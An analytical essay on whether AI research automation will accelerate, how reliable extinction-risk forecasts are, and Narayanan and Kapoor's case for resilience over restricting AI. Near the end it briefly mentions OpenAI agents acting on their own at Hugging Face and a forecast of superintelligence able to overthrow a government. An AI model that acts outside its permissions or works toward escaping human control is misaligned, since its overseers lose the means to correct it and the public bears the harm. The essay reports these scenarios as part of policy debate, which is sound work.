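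Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation has limits. It covered only two papers. Both graders were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. The core team, which chose the questions and interpreted the logs, includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so that others could check its work. Their collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or merely stuck to an early conclusion.

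Another weakness is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days; the original teams took months. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped the agents, since they didn't use the time they had. This is convincing for the two main runs, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of credit before it could test its best idea properly.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents, and the failures might disappear quickly. Two bad papers aren't enough to show whether they can, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same results.

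### What the later tests measured

Three months later, the best models looked much stronger on a different test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model proposes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out. The test has eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

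Their main measure is the computing time that the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 this ratio has doubled about every three months among the leading models. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating.

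TasteVal tests a real part of research, but on tasks with checkable answers. Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem, and a scoring program gives the model feedback on its progress. Opus 4.8, the model that failed the shadow evaluation, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts. So a model can choose experiments nearly as well as an expert when it has a score to aim at, and still write a paper that experts firmly reject. Some weaknesses did appear in both tests. On TasteVal, strong human participants measured how much results varied by chance before trusting an improvement, while Fable 5.1, one of the newer models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

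Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented components in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, only existing methods that the models had tuned, combined or modified. The human experts didn't invent anything either, because the tasks didn't require it, so the finding doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

A side experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn fits their view less well. In their November announcement of STABL, Kapoor and colleagues described "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, and the ratio roughly halved for both models they tried, one old and one newer. If the loss stays at about half, a model that can't see its score is only one doubling, or about three months, behind one that can. Four tasks and two models are too few to be sure of this, and someone else had still chosen the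 problem for the models. But the result shows no sign that the gap is growing.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has evidence on both kinds of task. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. The update adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by trial and error has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is unclear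 or slow to confirm.

METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Anthropic has found a similar weakness in a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Its Fable 5 model scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

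### The estimate behind the shorter forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

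The main new evidence came from METR's time inside Anthropic rather than from a benchmark or an open-ended test. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of their scenario.

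An estimate of this kind concerns the pace of real research, including whatever people still have to do themselves, so construct validity is a less pressing problem than it is for all the tests above. But outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast depends on the estimate, so it doesn't provide independent support.

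### How much does the slowest part matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster progress on checkable tasks will lead to an explosion, because research may still have to wait for the parts that AI can't speed up. These could include open-ended research, limited computing power, data from real-world experiments, or obstacles nobody has noticed yet because they are not holding anything back today. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

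Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI makes half of research 100 times faster, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.005 of what it was, so research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same amount, research goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% it goes about 50 times as fast.

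Narayanan and Kapoor say that where many stubborn bottlenecks remain, speeding up the other parts of research a hundredfold makes only a small difference overall. They are right if half the work resists automation. But if only a tenth does, nine years of progress would fit into one, which is a large difference. The dispute therefore depends on what share of research resists automation, which nobody has measured.

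We can't tell from the estimate for Anthropic what share of the work AI has sped up either. A 1.7-fold speed-up could mean that AI has made about 42% of the work 100 times faster and left the rest alone. In that case, even infinitely fast AI on the same tasks would not raise the total much above 1.7. But it could equally mean that AI has made 90% of the work a little less than twice as fast, which would leave room for a tenfold speed-up overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. That favours the second reading, though it can't rule out obstacles that appear only at higher speeds.

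The formula also treats the share as fixed, but the people who forecast an explosion expect it to change. Models may learn the open-ended parts, or companies may rearrange their research around what AI does well, for instance by running a thousand cheap experiments where a good researcher would have run ten.

Repeating the shadow evaluation with newer models would help show whether the resistant share is shrinking. Princeton University describes a plan to run new CRUX experiments every one to two months, but on 10 November Kapoor and colleagues were still citing the first results on AI research and promising repeats. Those results come from mid-2026 models. Opus 5.5 has since scored nearly three times as high as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and nobody knows how much of that gain would carry over to a question with no score attached.

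## Should extinction forecasts guide policy, and what do the authors want instead?

Many people who work on AI estimate the risk of human extinction, often called p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put it above 10% within the next decade. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also puts the risk at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give such estimates no weight.

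Narayanan and Kapoor argue from political philosophy that a government in a liberal democracy owes the people it restricts reasons they could accept, and that a contested belief is not such a reason. A gambler can ignore someone's odds on a horse race, but a minister who bans the release of a model because of a 10% risk of extinction has to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them for their own decisions.

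The premise is open to question, because the people whom a model might harm haven't agreed to that risk either. A government that declines to act also exposes them to it for contested reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, which is a respectable position but still a choice about who should bear the risk. Support for restriction also isn't limited to specialists. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development, though not to stop it.

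### Where could the number come from?

An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers. Forecasters call these comparable cases a reference class. People have proposed several for human extinction caused by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, so forecasting AI extinction risk differs from car insurance in degree.

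A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no physical law covers either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that comparison much shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

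That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. The main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 experts and superforecasters spent months on the questions and had incentives to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile too close to zero to see on the chart.

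Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly stories about what a powerful AI might do, with no quantitative model. The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the organisers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 5%, but it was one in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events.

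Such gaps greatly affect a cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. People also interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

### Can a track record expose an inflated forecast?

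Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trusting whichever forecasters have the best record, because the usual scores barely penalise someone who exaggerates rare risks. One of these, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

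Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to answer about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

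Those figures depend heavily on the setup. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the other 99 can't be used to detect the flaw. And because the forecasters answer different questions, luck on unrelated events far outweighs the small difference in skill.

A fairer test, which is not in the essay, gives both forecasters the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. If p is the true probability, the accurate forecaster's lead on each question is:

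ln(p / 0.01) if the event happens

ln((1 − p) / 0.99) if it does not

The accurate forecaster gains a little whenever nothing happens and usually loses more when something does. Over all the questions, the average lead is about 0.0025 and its variance is also about 0.0025, which makes the standard deviation 0.05. After N questions the expected lead is 0.0025N, while the typical effect of luck is 0.05√N. For 95% confidence the lead must be about 1.65 times the effect of luck:

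0.0025N = 1.65 × 0.05√N, so N ≈ 1,100

About 1,000 questions are therefore enough, and the number is similar with the Brier score. Gross exaggeration would show up with fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. So inflated forecasts of rare events can be detected if someone asks enough questions about such events.

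Skill on such questions may not carry over to extinction, which resembles none of them, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

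The same check also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters deserved more weight than AI experts, if either group deserved any. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since someone can predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge the consequences.

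Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts are too high. One reason they give is that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. This argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the bias is.

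A second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. But suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The overall probability is the average, about 5%, so reporting 5% is not exaggeration. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the score rewards reporting the average and suggest that the median might better express what a person believes, but a decision about a single event should be based on the average.

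### What forecasters and readers replied

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, published a reply in August 2024. She pointed out that words like "negligible" are forecasts too, only vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and she asked by how much.

Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was still contradictory. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that probabilities can help when the reference class is unclear. It is less useful as a guide to extinction forecasts, because forecasters could react to troop movements and learned within weeks whether Russia would invade.

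Hickman also suggested that people who disagree about extinction should look for nearer events that would change their minds, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar, earlier project from 2023, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. No question they could settle before 2030 accounted for most of the gap.

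A reader of the newsletter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

This objection succeeds against the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because there is no reference class for that claim either. It is weaker against the rest of the argument, because placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions doesn't require an estimate of the risk. But then the argument depends mostly on the premise about public justification, and less on statistics than the essay's title implies.

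### Newer estimates

More recent surveys mostly ask about catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, so their results are not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the 2022 tournament's figures for an AI catastrophe of this size. The institute surveyed a different panel of experts in May and June 2026. In September it launched a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models, which it described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

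| Year | Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI catastrophe | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 2.13% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe | 5% |
| 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe | 12.3% |

Between 2022 and 2026, AI improved faster than most participants had expected, yet the later experts gave a lower figure. This is most likely because the institute asked different people, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such medians mainly reflect how worried the people in each sample are. One of the AI models matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that an AI or a person can forecast catastrophe well.

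The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much experts' risk estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts and superforecasters are closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A government can prepare for harm on that scale without believing any extinction forecast.

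### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in two works from 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they started from their view that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. They concluded that testers who try to make a model misbehave can't certify that it is safe, so they should aim mainly to give early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

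*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and many others, applied similar reasoning to open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The paper proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, closed models and ordinary software. An assessor identifies a specific threat, examines the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of additional risk, and considers how easily people could defend against it. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, the research at the time was not good enough to determine the marginal risk.

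The test is a useful check on alarming demonstrations, because a chatbot that repeats instructions from a public website adds little risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each pass the test while together making an attack much easier. A lack of evidence about added risk also doesn't prove that the added risk is small.

### The case for extraordinary intervention

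In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that AI should be treated differently from earlier technologies. He called the original essay on normal technology one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI and agreed that it fitted the economic evidence so far, but he worried about self-improvement. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He also argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't anticipate, and that this forces governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

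Kapoor and Narayanan answered later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures but want stronger reasons for them.

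Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. Nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. Effective control would therefore require restricting open models, probably restricting paid access to closed ones too, and having governments decide what companies and researchers may publish.

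They also fear that such powers would keep growing with each new technology. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose original version would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Online banking and shopping later came to depend on encryption.

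These examples support the claim that early restrictions can be clumsy. They only weakly support the fear that restrictions always expand, because Congress narrowed the bill, and the courts and the executive eventually undid most of the limits on encryption. Still, the essay's request that advocates say where they would stop is fair.

On 12 June 2026, with this debate still unsettled, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The executive branch acted alone, and the burden fell on users who had done nothing wrong, so the order meets at least two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria for an extraordinary policy. Some AI companies also want stronger rules. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supported transparency laws in 2025 but has since written that the risks have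 arrived and require binding regulation. A law imposing such regulation would be less extraordinary by those criteria because a legislature would have passed it.

### What resilience would involve

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, with cybersecurity as their model. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and distributed fixes faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. Software that finds flaws at a scale no human could match has been freely available for years, and it helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

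For AI-assisted hacking, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends:

- using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems, which often can't afford to do it themselves
- paying security researchers to report flaws in more than just technology companies' products.

An attacker who wants to use a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The recommended measures therefore include:

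- screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly
- tracking access to dangerous materials
- using AI to assess the dangers of new compounds
- asking trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help, so that governments can find the gaps first.

All of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But they have some of the drawbacks that Kapoor and Narayanan object to elsewhere. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for example, is precautionary and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. It is still much narrower than licensing AI models, and it applies to a step that an attacker can't easily avoid.

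Kapoor and Narayanan attribute underinvestment in resilience to the way the US government works. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, in a system where many people can block a decision. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and doing so feels fair because those companies created the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it is also a reason to doubt that their preferred policy will be adopted.

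### Can defences arrive in time?

The most serious objection is that some harms may come faster than anyone can build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. A hospital that wants to protect itself has to go through that process, so the bottlenecks that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow AI's effects on the economy would also slow defences, while leaving attackers mostly unaffected.

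Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, and that teenagers brought down major websites. Society could safely learn from those attacks because almost nobody died, but it could not learn about an engineered pandemic in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

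People who expect rapid self-improvement think there may be very little time. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down. Better-defended hospitals would do little against such a system, and most of the measures in the May essay address human misuse, not an AI system that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Christiano's figure is a subjective probability of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but rejecting it doesn't establish that there is plenty of time.

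Part of the disagreement is about how useful a delay would be. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run, but they doubt that it can gain more than a few months. A few months is plenty of time to fix a software flaw that engineers can repair in a week. Replacing the computers in a country's hospitals takes years, so the delay would help there only if the work had already begun.
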